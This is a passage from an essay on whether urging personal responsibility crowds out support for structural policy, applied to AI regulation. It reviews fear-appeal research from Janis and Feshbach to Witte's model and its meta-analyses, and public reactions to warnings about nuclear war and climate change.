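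In the first, 201 people recruited online read about two policies. One was a green-energy nudge, in which the government would make power companies enrol customers in a renewable plan that they could leave. The other was a tax of $40 per ton of carbon. Participants then imagined they were policymakers. Half could adopt the tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, and only 55% adopted the tax, with or without the nudge.

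The later experiments varied the description of the tax, the participants and the order of the questions.

| Experiment | Support for the tax when it was the only option, or came first | Support when the nudge was also an option, or came first | Significant at the 5% level? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 70% | 55% | Yes |
| Repeat of the first | 72% | 63% | No |
| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost to consumers | 46% | 38% | No |
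| New sample, stressing the cost | 45% | 26% | Yes |
| Questions in a different order | 61% | 43% | Yes |
| Same, with public policy graduates | 76% | 59% | Yes |
| Same, with the general public again | 70% | 60% | No |

The effect was in the same direction in all seven comparisons, and the pooled effect is 0.30 standard deviations. That is a drop of about 15 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that splits people evenly, where the standard deviation is 50 points.

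A general dislike of adopting two policies at once does not seem to explain the result, because support for the carbon tax stayed at 44% when the researchers replaced the green nudge with one that enrolled workers in pension plans. When both policies were about pensions, the effect returned, and offering the pension nudge first reduced support for expanding social security from 59% to 41%. People who had first considered the tax liked the nudge as much as anyone else. The effect also appeared among the policy graduates, over half of whom had held a job that involved public policy in some way.

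Hagmann, Ho and Loewenstein think the nudge gives people false hope. Most participants would rather avoid an expensive tax, so they are glad to believe in a cheap substitute, and they rated the nudge as at least roughly as effective as the tax, although the tax would do far more. The last experiment tested this explanation by giving more information to some of the people who considered the nudge first. Support for the tax was 72% among those told that the nudge's total effect would be small because most emissions come from other sources, and 73% among those told that the government could use the tax revenue to cut other taxes. Either piece of information was enough to remove the drop in support for the tax, and neither changed support for the nudge much.

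These results apply less directly to personal conduct than they may seem to, because the nudge was a government policy and citizens had to do nothing except keep their tariff. In the first few experiments, everyone had read about the nudge, including those who could adopt only the tax. Having the nudge as an alternative therefore lowered support for the tax in those experiments, and merely hearing about it may have no effect.

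Werfel's experiment in Japan, which Chater and Loewenstein cite, more closely resembles a campaign for personal restraint. Households that had to report what they did to save energy supported a carbon tax less than households that did not have to, and support was especially low among those that reported the most. Werfel thought that reporting had made individual actions seem more important relative to regulation.

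### Critics and pooled results

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein replied to Chater and Loewenstein in the same journal. He wrote *Nudge* with Thaler and later worked in the US government. Sunstein says he has dealt with well over 2,000 regulations and knows of no case in which a measure aimed at individuals stopped a structural one. He dismisses the surveys as "unreliable non-evidence" because, he argues, telling a volunteer about a nudge is nothing like passing a law. He also doubts that anyone can blame BP's interest in footprints for the lack of carbon taxes in Britain and the United States.

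Chater and Loewenstein reply that they never thought crowding out was a main cause of inaction on climate, and that other senior officials have told them of cases where the promise of nudges did weaken support for reform. Neither side's recollections are strong evidence. Sunstein is right that the participants were not making real decisions, but he goes too far in saying that nothing follows from their answers, because politicians pay some attention to what voters want. Chater and Loewenstein also go too far when they describe the studies in their favour as "all showing large and highly statistically significant" effects, since three of the seven carbon-tax comparisons were not significant.

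Thaler replies that a better policy can lose support only if it was politically feasible, and he thinks the company pensions that Chater and Loewenstein admire were never coming back. Britain enrols workers in pension plans automatically and lets them opt out, and only about 8% do. A critic who held out for a compulsory scheme might have ended up with nothing.

The psychologists Jiaying Zhao and Frances Chen argue that structural policies often need individual ones. In 2015 Vancouver banned food waste from garbage bins and gave residents compost bins, but years later the garbage still contained a lot of food. Moving compost bins closer to people's doors raised composting substantially. Zhao and Chen also mention that England's charge for plastic bags increased support for other charges on waste. This supports their argument less than they suppose, because the charge was itself a change in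 the rules. Chater and Loewenstein agree that the two kinds of policy can work together, but they object when someone offers the weaker kind as a substitute for the stronger.

Single experiments on this question disagree, so studies that pool them are helpful. Researchers use the term *spillover* for the effect of one green act in making another more likely (positive) or less likely (negative). *Meta-analysis of pro-environmental behaviour spillover* (Maki, Carrico and colleagues, 2019) combined 77 results from 22 studies and some unpublished data. Getting people to do one green act raised their intention to do another by 0.17 standard deviations, but lowered actual behaviour by 0.03 and support for environmental policy by 0.01. On a question that splits people evenly, 0.01 standard deviations is half a percentage point. This last effect is so close to zero that it hardly supports Chater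 and Loewenstein, who cite it as evidence that private action undermines policy.

*More green than gray?* (Geiger, Brick and colleagues, 2021) updated the analysis with 38 studies and 26,613 participants. It found strong evidence that green acts have no spillover effect on other behaviour, and weak evidence that they have none on intentions. It did not cover policy support. Positive spillover was most likely when researchers gave people a reason for the first act, left them free to choose, appealed to what is right and did not pay or fine them.

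The small average effect and the large drops in the carbon-tax experiments are compatible because they measure different things. People who have started recycling do not, on average, change their minds about taxes, but people offered a painful policy and an easy one tend to choose only the easy one if they think it might be enough. An average near zero may also hide effects in both directions. Zhao and Chen cite experiments in which people supported a carbon tax more after thinking about how their green habits reflected their values, whereas Werfel's Japanese households supported it less after listing what they had done. The first group may have taken their habits as a sign of who they were, and the second as a sign that they had done enough.

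### Who has to use AI responsibly?

Maitra, Lang and Hernández Jurado (2025) make this criticism of the AI industry in *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability*. They begin with fans who attacked Taylor Swift over the alleged use of AI in a music video, and argue that such moralising lets companies and governments avoid responsibility. They accept that users have some responsibility, and think it was fair for courts to fine lawyers for citing cases that a chatbot invented.

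The closest parallel to the carbon footprint is AI's energy use, which reports often give per query. When Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, remarked that politeness to a chatbot wastes computing power, some people urged users to be less polite, and researchers calculated how much energy a thank-you uses. Maitra and colleagues would rather governments required companies to measure and disclose their energy use and run cleaner data centres.

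Suppose, to use invented but reasonable numbers, that a query uses 0.3 watt-hours and a user sends 20 a day. Her queries would use about 2.2 kilowatt-hours a year, roughly what an electric oven uses in an hour. A data centre that drew 100 megawatts all year would use as much electricity as 400 million such users. A per-query figure can therefore mislead her if she takes it as a reason to type less. But if she also learns how small her share is, she is in much the same position as the participants who read that the nudge would do little and went on to support the tax.

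Another common answer to AI's harms is AI literacy, the knowledge people need to use AI well. OpenAI tells users that ChatGPT can make mistakes and that they should check important information. The companion app Replika carries a warning that its AI "is not equipped to give advice". Maitra and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistants misrepresented the news 45% of the time, in the same confident tone as when they got it right. They ask why teenagers can freely use products that need such warnings, and point out that Replika had no effective age check. The warnings may still be worth having, because a careful user can catch an invented quotation and no regulator will be there to do it for her. But her care protects her only from AI systems she uses herself. It does not help when an employer's software rejects her application, and it would not help if a company lost control of a dangerous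 model.

Retraining is the hardest of these cases to judge because advice to retrain often helps the person who gets it. A translator who learns a new trade may keep her income whatever the government does. In focus groups held by Seismic, which studies public attitudes to AI, workers saw retraining as their own responsibility.

In Chater and Loewenstein's account, most American companies promised their workers a predictable pension until the 1980s. Employers then moved the cost and the risk to workers, and financial firms began to pay for research on how to get workers to save more. Something similar could happen with AI if employers gained from automation while workers paid for their own retraining. A structural solution would make employers or the state pay for the training and for workers' rent while they took it. But Thaler's point applies here too. If no government is about to adopt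 such a policy, a union would not help its members by telling them to wait for one.

The pattern that Chater and Loewenstein describe does seem to exist in AI, but it is much less clear that it reduces support for regulation. Maitra and colleagues say that the moral framing often crowds out the political one because public debate has limited room, but their evidence is studies of how people talk about climate change. The carbon-tax experiments were about energy and pensions, and the pooled studies were about green behaviour, so none of this research tested crowding out for AI. For now, the claim that telling people to use AI responsibly reduces their support for AI laws is a guess from other fields, and the best pooled evidence from those fields suggests that the average effect would be tiny.

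Researchers could test this for AI with a fairly simple experiment. They could give one group tips on responsible use, a second group the same tips with a sentence on how little the tips do about the larger dangers, and a third group an article on something else. They could then ask everyone whether they support a specific law and, because saying so takes little effort, also offer them the chance to send a message to a legislator.

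### What personal conduct can add

The best reply to Chater and Loewenstein is that private conduct can make people better at politics, for instance by building skill. Psychology Today's *The Chicken, the Egg, and the Algorithm* argues that redesigning an algorithm cannot teach anyone the judgement to use it well. It adds that arguing over whether to change people or systems first gives both sides an excuse to wait. Someone who has spent a month checking a chatbot's answers has some idea of how it fails and can better judge whether a proposed rule would help.

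Conduct can also make a person more credible. Coxon's warning carries more weight because he gave up his job at Anthropic before giving it. Critics of Greta Thunberg attacked her for using plastic bottles, which Maitra and colleagues see as a distraction from those with more power over the climate. They are probably right, but the attack also shows that opponents look for hypocrisy. A campaigner against AI companies who drafts her speeches with their products can expect similar attacks. Spokespeople therefore have a reason to be careful, but it applies much less to the millions of people whose habits nobody examines.

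The third benefit is political identity. A person who turns down an AI tool because she objects to how its maker behaves may come to think of herself as someone who cares about the issue, and so be readier to join a campaign when asked. The experiments on habits and values are some evidence for this. Zhao and Chen suggest that the first act should feel rewarding, and they expect people to do less afterwards if it feels like a punishment. By that reasoning, asking someone to give up a chatbot she depends on at work could easily backfire, while an evening with other people who are worried about AI might lead her to do more. The evening would also put her in contact with others, and on Young's account she would have to act with others anyway to meet her responsibility.

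A campaign could ask people to act individually and admit that this will do little without a law. The carbon-tax experiments suggest that this would protect support for the law, and participants who learned how little the nudge would do still supported the nudge. But they only had to tick a box, and people may not make the effort to give up a useful tool once they know how little that achieves.

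## When do frightening messages change behaviour?

People are less likely to make an effort if they expect it to achieve little. For over seventy years, psychologists have studied how that expectation affects people who are also frightened, mostly by giving volunteers a health warning and seeing whether they follow the advice that comes with it.

### From toothbrushes to protection motivation

In 1953 Irving Janis and Seymour Feshbach gave first-year students at a Connecticut high school one of three illustrated talks on dental hygiene. The most frightening talk showed diseased mouths and warned that infections could spread and cause paralysis, kidney damage or blindness. The mildest mostly explained how teeth grow. All three gave the same advice about brushing. A fourth group heard a talk about the human eye. A week later the researchers asked the students how they now brushed their teeth.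 The share who had moved towards the advice, minus the share who had moved away from it, was 36% for the mildest talk, 22% for the middle one, 8% for the most frightening and zero for the talk about the eye.

Each group had only about 50 students, so 36% is about 18 students and 8% is about four, and the researchers relied on what the students told them. But the result suggested a simple theory, the *curvilinear model*, which holds that some fear motivates people, while too much makes them avoid or disparage the message (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, *Appealing to Fear*, 2015).

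Later evidence has given the theory little support. Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled 21 samples in which researchers had compared at least three levels of fear. On average, highly frightening messages did 0.05 standard deviations worse than moderately frightening ones, which is practically no difference. The plausible range ran from 0.34 worse to 0.24 better, so a modest effect in either direction remains possible.

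In Janis's account, fear drives action, and people do whatever makes the fear go away. In 1970 Howard Leventhal proposed instead that two processes run side by side, danger control and fear control, which Witte later adopted. A smoker might book a clinic appointment to reduce the danger and, the same afternoon, throw away the frightening leaflet to reduce the fear.

One of Leventhal's own experiments showed that fear alone was not enough to make people act. In 1965 he and two colleagues gave Yale students booklets about tetanus, some much more frightening than others. The frightening version made students keener on vaccination but no more likely to get vaccinated. Some students also received a campus map showing the health centre and a request to work out when they could go. Of these, 28% got vaccinated, against 3% of those who had only the warning. The map and request seemed to work only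 when combined with some fear, because students who received them without a warning did not go for the vaccination.

Ronald Rogers's *protection motivation theory* (1975) focused on the beliefs a warning produces rather than the feeling of fear. Rogers started with beliefs about how bad the harm would be, how likely it was, and whether the recommended response would prevent it. He multiplied the three together, so a zero for any one meant no motivation to act. On this account, a man who thinks lung cancer is terrible and expects to get it will still go on smoking if he sees no point in quitting after thirty years. Experiments did not support the multiplication, and in 1983 Rogers dropped it and added self-efficacy to the list.

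A leaflet writer can use his theory to understand what each part of the leaflet is for. According to *Integrating communication dimensions into health models*, facts about the likelihood and severity of harm affect how people judge the threat, and facts about what the remedy achieves affect how they judge their ability to cope. But the theory explained little about people who read the leaflet and scoff at it.

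### Witte's two appraisals

Witte's *extended parallel process model* (1992) tries to explain why some people act on a frightening message and others scoff at it. The model combines Leventhal's two processes with Rogers's four beliefs, as *Threat, efficacy, and the ambivalent role of COVID-19 news* describes.

A person first judges how severe the threat is and whether it could affect her. If she thinks it is trivial or remote, she stops there, and the message produces *no response*. *Efficacy and Threat Language in PFAS Messaging* gives the example of PFAS, a group of industrial chemicals that can contaminate drinking water. People who have never heard of PFAS, or who know they are harmful but believe their own water is clean, have little reason to read on.

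If the threat seems serious enough to frighten her, she then considers whether the remedy would work (response efficacy) and whether she could carry it out (self-efficacy). If she believes both, she moves into *danger control* and might look for more information or decide to get vaccinated. If she doubts either, fear takes over and she moves into *fear control*. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* gives examples of fear control that include avoiding the subject, playing down the risk and rejecting the message.

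In Witte's model, perceived threat determines how strongly people respond, and perceived efficacy determines whether they respond to the danger or to their own fear. A more frightening message should therefore help people who believe they can act but make things worse for people who don't. Fear control can also succeed in reducing fear. A woman who has persuaded herself that the warning is nonsense may feel calm, so researchers who measured only her fear could mistake her for someone the warning never reached.

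### Two people who are equally afraid

In 1996 Witte and three colleagues turned the model into a short questionnaire for health workers. It has twelve statements, three for each of the four beliefs. If people rate their agreement with each from 1 to 5, every belief gets a score between 3 and 15. The health worker adds the two efficacy scores and subtracts the two threat scores. A positive result suggests danger control, and a negative one suggests fear control.

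Suppose two women learn that their homes have high levels of radon, and both believe a ventilation system would solve the problem. One owns her house and can afford the system. The other rents, and her landlord refuses to install one.

| Belief | Owner | Tenant |
|---|---|---|
| Severity | 14 | 14 |
| Susceptibility | 12 | 12 |
| **Threat** | **26** | **26** |
| Response efficacy | 14 | 14 |
| Self-efficacy | 14 | 5 |
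| **Efficacy** | **28** | **19** |
| **Efficacy minus threat** | **+2** | **−7** |

The model predicts that the owner will call a contractor, while the tenant will try to reduce her fear rather than the radon, perhaps by deciding that radon tests are unreliable. A leaflet about lung cancer would only frighten her more, and telling her that the work is easy would not help because it isn't easy for her. A law requiring landlords to install ventilation would raise her self-efficacy more than any leaflet.

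The arithmetic is cruder than the theory. Suppose a second leaflet raises both women's susceptibility scores from 12 to 15. The owner's result falls to −1, which classifies her as being in fear control even though she still has the money and the contractor's number. It seems unlikely that she would react that way, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no general sign that raising fear from moderate to high does harm. A third woman with a threat score of 8 and an efficacy score of 10 would get +2, the same as the owner's original score, but she is hardly worried and will probably do nothing. The score is useful for sorting people who already feel threatened, as long as nobody treats a difference of a point or two as meaningful.

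### What the pooled experiments found

Many experiments have tested parts of these theories, and several teams have pooled the results. In an influential 2000 meta-analysis, Witte and Mike Allen concluded that strong fear appeals with strong efficacy messages changed behaviour most, and that strong fear appeals with weak efficacy messages produced the most defensive responses. Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used much stricter criteria. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy independently and then measured behaviour, and they found six. Tannenbaum and colleagues included far more experiments, and Bigsby and Albarracín (2022), in *Self- and Response Efficacy Information in Fear Appeals*, reanalysed much of the same material to separate the two kinds of efficacy.

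The table gives effects in standard deviations. The figures for Witte and Allen are Bigsby and Albarracín's conversions of the original correlations.

| Meta-analysis | Evidence | Outcome | Main results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witte and Allen | 12 studies of response efficacy statements and 11 of self-efficacy statements | Behaviour (attitudes and intentions analysed separately) | 0.26 for response efficacy statements, 0.25 for self-efficacy statements |
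| Peters, Ruiter and Kok | 6 experiments | Behaviour only | Threat: 0.31 when efficacy was high, no significant effect when it was low |
| Tannenbaum and colleagues | 248 samples, 27,372 people | Attitudes, intentions and behaviour combined | 0.29 overall; 0.43 with an efficacy statement, 0.21 without |
| Bigsby and Albarracín | 158 comparisons, 19,736 people | Intentions and behaviour combined | 0.31 overall; 0.35 with information that the remedy works, 0.18 without |

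An average effect of about 0.3 is respectable for a leaflet or a short film, but it is not purely an effect of fear. Where a study offered a choice of comparison groups, Tannenbaum and colleagues compared the frightening message with no message, so the difference includes whatever people learned from the plain advice. Only 71 of the 248 samples came from studies that asked participants how afraid they felt. In those studies, the messages clearly frightened people, but they may also have caused disgust or anger.

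Both of the large meta-analyses averaged different outcomes together, so their combined figures don't measure behaviour alone. Most of Bigsby and Albarracín's samples measured either intention or behaviour but not both. Since large changes in intention tend to produce smaller changes in behaviour, the combined figures may overstate how much the messages change behaviour. Tannenbaum and colleagues also analysed behaviour separately. Messages that stressed both how severe a danger was and how exposed the audience was had an effect on behaviour between 0.24 and 0.63. For messages that stressed severity alone, the range was −0.08 to 0.42, so they may have had no effect on behaviour. A warning that describes a catastrophe without showing people how it could reach them resembles the messages that stressed severity alone.

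### Which kind of efficacy matters?

Efficacy information seems to matter more than fear. In Peters, Ruiter and Kok's six experiments, raising efficacy changed behaviour by 0.71 when the threat was high and had no effect when it was low. Bigsby and Albarracín examined 19 comparisons in which researchers varied the efficacy information within frightening messages. People who read that they could do something useful scored 0.79 higher than people who read nothing about this, or who read that the remedy was difficult or ineffective. The two teams take opposite sides in the dispute over fear appeals, but both find that efficacy adds more than twice as much to a frightening message as fear adds to a message in general.

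Researchers disagree about which kind of efficacy matters more. Ruiter, Kessels and colleagues (2014), in *Sixty years of fear appeal research*, reviewed six meta-analyses and put self-efficacy first, meaning people's belief that they can carry out the recommended action. Bigsby and Albarracín instead found that frightening messages were more effective when they said the action works, while reassuring people that they could carry it out seemed to add nothing (0.29 with the reassurance and 0.31 without). They advise anyone writing a fear appeal to always say that the recommended action works.

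This conclusion calls for caution, first because only one of the 84 papers that Bigsby and Albarracín used had varied the two kinds of efficacy separately, so it depends mostly on comparisons between different studies. Second, they coded the content of the messages, and a message can include the words "It'll be easy" without convincing anyone. An earlier meta-analysis by Sheeran and colleagues, which they summarise, looked at whether people's beliefs had changed. Interventions that raised only response efficacy had an effect of 0.38, and those that raised both kinds had an effect of 0.98. This suggests that self-efficacy matters but that a sentence of encouragement is a poor way to produce it, and Leventhal's map of the campus may have been a better way.

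### Does fear without a remedy backfire?

Researchers agree that frightening messages work better on people who believe they can act, but disagree about how the messages affect everyone else. Tannenbaum and colleagues distinguish a weak claim, that a fear appeal without an efficacy statement is less effective, from a strong claim, that it backfires and leaves people less inclined to take the advice than if they had never seen the message. They accepted the weak claim and rejected the strong one because messages without an efficacy statement still had a positive average effect of 0.21. They also reported finding no circumstances in which fear appeals backfire.

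Kok, Peters and colleagues (2018), in *Ignoring theory and misinterpreting evidence*, argue that the evidence does not support even the claim that fear appeals work on average, and that health psychologists keep promoting them anyway. According to John Malouff's reply, *What constitutes evidence that fear appeals have positive effects on health behaviour?*, their view rests on the lack of any convincing experiment showing that fear appeals change the behaviour of people who lack self-efficacy, as smokers, the target of many such messages, do. White and Albarracín (2018) replied with *Investigating Belief Falsehood. Fear Appeals Do Change Behavior in Experimental Laboratory Studies*. Dolores Albarracín also worked on both of the large meta-analyses, and Peters, Ruiter and Kok all worked on the critique, so the dispute is largely between two teams that have pooled the evidence differently.

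Tannenbaum and colleagues' average effect of 0.21 for frightening messages without an efficacy statement doesn't show how those messages affect people who feel helpless, because many readers may already believe they can act. Most people who read a leaflet about tooth decay, for example, already know that brushing helps and that they can do it. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that four-fifths of the audience believe they can act and respond by 0.30, while the rest feel helpless and respond by −0.15. The average is 0.8 × 0.30 − 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.21, the same as in the meta-analysis, even though the message backfired on one person in five.

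Experiments that test the same threat at low and high efficacy are more informative. Tannenbaum and colleagues list the results of several such experiments, and the table shows five of them. Each figure is the effect of the more threatening message, with the number of people in brackets.

| Recommended action | Outcome | Low efficacy | High efficacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seek help for bulimia | Behaviour | −0.60 (22) | 1.40 (22) |
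| Use condoms to prevent HIV | Intention | −0.19 (30) | 0.76 (30) |
| Give up smoking | Intention | −0.01 (277) | 0.81 (278) |
| Avoid tobacco (adults) | Intention | −0.34 (31) | 0.27 (38) |
| Exercise to prevent heart attacks | Intention | 1.42 (40) | 1.22 (40) |

The first four fit Witte's model well. In the bulimia study, some people read that getting help would be easy and others that it would probably be difficult to admit the problem to a stranger. The threat worked very well on the first group and seems, if anything, to have put the second group off. But with only 22 people, a result of −0.60 could easily be chance. The largest of the five, on smoking, found that the threat had no effect at low efficacy, rather than a harmful one. In the exercise study, the threat worked slightly better on women who received no efficacy message at all. An experiment that G. C. Chu published in 1966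 also fits the model poorly. It measured behaviour, and raising fear from moderate to high helped people with low efficacy most (1.06), helped those with high efficacy less (0.36) and slightly discouraged those in between (−0.18).

On this evidence, a frightening message is more likely to have no effect on people who see no remedy than to make them behave worse. Kok and colleagues are right that we can learn little about such people from the average, but the lack of good experiments is also a weak basis for saying that fear appeals don't work. Even Peters, Ruiter and Kok, in their strict analysis of six experiments, found that fear appeals work on some audiences.

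A message might also do harm that these outcomes don't show. Someone who scoffs at a leaflet about smoking may smoke no more than before but be harder to persuade next time. Janis and Feshbach looked for something like this by presenting their students, after the talks, with an argument that it didn't matter what kind of toothbrush they used. Those who had heard the mildest talk resisted it best.

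### An experiment that could settle it

The two sides could test their disagreement by randomly assigning people to four groups, combining a strong or weak threat with a message that raises or lowers efficacy. Researchers would check that people's beliefs about efficacy had changed, then record what people did some weeks later, for example from clinic records, rather than what they said they intended to do. The key result would be the effect of the stronger threat on people with low efficacy. If it were small but positive, Tannenbaum's team would be right, and if it were clearly negative, the strong version of the claim would be right. An effect very close to zero would mean that the stronger threat was useless for these people but harmless.

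*The Impacts of Social Marketing Campaigns on Breast Cancer Awareness and Screening* describes an experiment that came close to this design, varying both threat and efficacy among 488 women in China. The effect of each depended on the other, as Witte predicts, but the experiment measured whether the women intended to examine their breasts, not whether they did.

Detecting these effects also takes large samples. If the effect of a threat is 0.3 standard deviations larger at high efficacy than at low, an experiment needs about 350 people in each of its four groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. If a strong threat made people with low efficacy do worse by 0.1 standard deviations, the same chance of detecting that backfire would require nearly 1,600 people in each of the two low-efficacy groups. Bigsby and Albarracín found ten comparisons in which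 the message itself cast doubt on people's ability to act, with 575 participants in all. The average effect was 0.09, and the plausible range, from −0.05 to 0.23, includes a slight backfire.

These groups are so small for an ethical reason. To lower efficacy, a researcher has to frighten people about a disease and then tell them that they will struggle to prevent it or that the remedy is unreliable, and researchers understandably dislike doing this to patients. They could instead recruit people who already differ in what they can do, like the owner and the tenant, but those people would differ in other ways too.

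### From health to AI

It is uncertain how far these findings apply to AI, because most of the experiments concern private acts with a known remedy. About 80% of Bigsby and Albarracín's comparisons were about health. Researchers have applied Witte's model to vaccination, and *Information Source–Message Effect on Consumers' Intentions to Adhere to Food Safety Practices* applies it to cooking raw chicken, where the remedy includes using a thermometer. Political topics are rare, though Tannenbaum and colleagues' list includes a 1975 experiment on the energy crisis and a 1985 experiment on election campaigns.

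For environment and society, the category closest to AI risk, one meta-analysis found discouraging results and another found uncertain ones. Bigsby and Albarracín estimated an average effect of 0.06, the smallest of their ten categories, compared with 0.55 for cancer. Tannenbaum and colleagues, who also counted attitudes, estimated 0.24, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.45. Each estimate for environment and society comes from 13 samples or fewer.

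A campaign for an AI law may take years, but researchers measured the outcome on the same day as the message in about four-fifths of the samples for which Tannenbaum and colleagues give the delay. They waited longer than two weeks in only about one in nine. Fear appeals had about twice as much effect on one-off acts, such as getting vaccinated, as on acts that people have to repeat (0.43 against 0.21). A warning about AI might therefore get someone to sign a petition more easily than to attend meetings every month, though nobody has shown that this pattern holds for politics.

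The biggest difference is the remedy. One tetanus message in Bigsby and Albarracín's collection calls vaccination "the single most efficacious measure" against the disease. This is a claim about response efficacy, and it is true. By contrast, a nurse who is frightened of AI and thinks of writing to her senator might score 14 for severity, 12 for susceptibility and 14 for self-efficacy, but only 5 for response efficacy. Her total would be −7, the same as the tenant's.

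The tenant knows what would work but can't do it, while the nurse can write the letter but doesn't expect it to work. She needs evidence that letters like hers have some effect, rather than practical help. Part of that effect depends on how many other people write, but Witte's four beliefs don't cover whether a group can succeed (collective efficacy) or whether one more member would help it (participatory efficacy).

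## How did people respond to warnings about nuclear war and climate change?

Nuclear war and climate change are the nearest precedents for AI risk, because individuals can't remove either danger by taking precautions on their own. They can, however, join others in pressing governments to act. Researchers have studied how the public responded to frightening messages about both dangers, and have also compared frightening and hopeful messages about climate change.

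### *The Day After*

On 20 November 1983, the American network ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on the United States. About 100 million people watched it (Overpeck, 2012, *Remember! It's Only a Movie!*). Some teachers had worried that it would do children more harm than good, while other observers had expected it to set off a wave of protest. Dozens of research teams studied the audience. In *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*, the social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed their results along with four decades of surveys.

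The film's clearest effect was to make people spend more time thinking about nuclear war. This included people who had not watched it, so the publicity around the film probably mattered more than the film itself. The effect faded after several weeks. People also became gloomier about whether there would be food, medical care or many survivors after an attack, and both viewers and non-viewers reported more hopelessness.

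More than a dozen studies, which questioned people from minutes to months after the broadcast, found no effect on their attitudes to arms control or defence spending. That may be partly because about 77% of Americans already supported a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, which left little room for an increase, and because the film showed the aftermath of a war without discussing how to prevent one. But a 1970 study of an earlier film, *Hiroshima-Nagasaki: 1945*, had found much the same pattern. That film made people more anxious and less keen to survive a nuclear war, and did not change which policies they preferred.

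Few people acted. The White House, Congress and the newspapers did not receive large numbers of letters or calls. Some viewers called a free number given on television or contacted groups such as Physicians for Social Responsibility, but mostly to ask for information.

*Fallout From The Day After* (Schofield and Pavelchak, 1989) has the most interesting results, because it surveyed the same households two weeks before the broadcast of the film *The Day After* and again afterwards. After the broadcast, people felt less able to help prevent a nuclear war and more passive about it. Yet they were more likely to say that they intended to act against nuclear weapons, especially if they had watched the film. The film seems to have raised concern and stated willingness to act, but not to have changed support for policies.

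Oddly, people felt less effective but more willing to act. One explanation is that the film reminded them of something they already cared about, and that saying they intended to act took no effort. The drop in efficacy is less certain than the other findings, because Fiske concluded from the studies available to her that the film had essentially no effect on people's sense of political efficacy. Since the publicity reached nearly everyone, Schofield and Pavelchak had no unexposed group for comparison, so other news in a tense period of the Cold War could have caused some of the changes.

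Comparing viewers with non-viewers doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups differed from the start. The thesis *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war* found that people who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch, and it detected no effect of watching.

### Activists, survivalists and everyone else

People surveyed in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and people in Chicago put it at one in two. About 70% of Americans rated their own chances of surviving one as poor, up from about 40% in the 1950s. Yet most people seldom worried about nuclear war, and did not write to politicians, sign petitions or give money to campaigns. Fiske compared the average American to a friend of hers with cancer, who had reason to think she had a one-third chance of dying from it, believed she could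 do nothing to change the odds, and went on with her normal life.

Observers at the time often attributed people's inaction on nuclear war to denial or "psychic numbing". Fiske (1987), in *People's Reactions to Nuclear War*, offered a more ordinary explanation: people treat nuclear war much as they treat other political issues. Most citizens pay little attention to politics and do almost nothing about it beyond voting, if they vote at all. She also warned psychologists who were active on nuclear weapons against assuming that everyone else shared their views. Her explanation suggests that people who hear of a mortal danger and carry on as normal are not necessarily paralysed by fear, but it does not explain why a minority did act.

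The psychologists Tyler and McGraw studied that minority in 1983 and found two very different kinds of active people. Anti-nuclear activists thought that citizens could prevent a nuclear war but that nobody could survive one. *Survivalists*, who built shelters and stored food, thought that people could survive a war but not prevent it. The table compares both groups with most other people, using Fiske's summary of this and other studies.

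| | Can citizens help prevent a nuclear war? | Could they survive one? | How much do they worry? | What do they do? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-nuclear activists | Yes | No | More than average, in some studies | Write to politicians, give money, campaign |
| Survivalists | No | Yes | Little | Build shelters, store food, plan evacuations |
| Most people | They doubt it | No | Seldom | Nothing |

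Activists and survivalists both thought about nuclear war a lot, and each group did what it believed would help. Nearly everyone believed the danger was serious, so that belief did not distinguish these groups. Activists held citizens responsible for preventing war, whereas survivalists held historical forces responsible. Some studies found that activists were more worried, angrier and less hopeless than other people, which fits Klandermans's finding that anger can help lead willing people to participate.

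People who worried little were not always optimistic. In a survey that Fiske cites, researchers identified a group they called altruistic fatalists, who thought that nuclear war was quite possible and that nobody could prevent it. They reported little anxiety and thought that in the meantime they should work for the good of humanity. They already accepted the danger, so frightening them further would not have addressed their disagreement with campaigners about whether anyone could stop it.

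The comparison does not prove that believing in one's own political power causes activism. People may feel effective because they campaign, and activists also tended to have family and friends who supported their activism. Still, the idea that frightening people was the wrong approach reached the movement itself. *Scared stiff* (1986), an essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that activists' "bombing run" tactics had numbed many people, and recommended anger, love, hope and action instead.

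### A doom message in 63 countries

Climate campaigners had the same argument a generation later. In 2009 Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported two studies in which frightening images of climate change attracted attention but generally did little to make people feel personally engaged. Unthreatening images connected with everyday concerns were better at engaging them. In 2011 Feinberg and Willer reported that dire messages could reduce people's belief in global warming because the messages clashed with their belief that the world is just.

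In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) tested a frightening message on a much larger scale. They randomly assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of 11 short exercises or to a control group that read a literary passage. One exercise gave people "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. In another, people wrote a letter that a child they knew would read in the future, describing what they were doing about the climate.

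The researchers then measured four outcomes. Participants rated their belief in climate change and their support for nine policies, such as higher carbon taxes, from 0 to 100. They said whether they would share a fact about food and emissions on social media. They could also do a tedious task, picking out numbers with an even first digit and an odd second digit. For each page they finished, up to eight, the researchers paid for a real tree.

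The doom message produced different results on different outcomes:

- It raised willingness to share by 12.1%, more than any other exercise, and it did so even among people who mostly doubted climate change.
- It lowered support for climate policy among people whose belief in climate change was low to moderate. The best exercise for policy support was writing the letter, which raised it by 2.6 points on average.
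- It reduced the number of trees people planted. No exercise increased tree planting in the main analysis, and several others also reduced it.

A campaign that chose its messages by how many people said they would share them would therefore have picked the doom message, and might have lost support for its policies among doubters. This sample had few doubters (the average belief score was about 86 out of 100), so the loss could matter more in a more sceptical audience.

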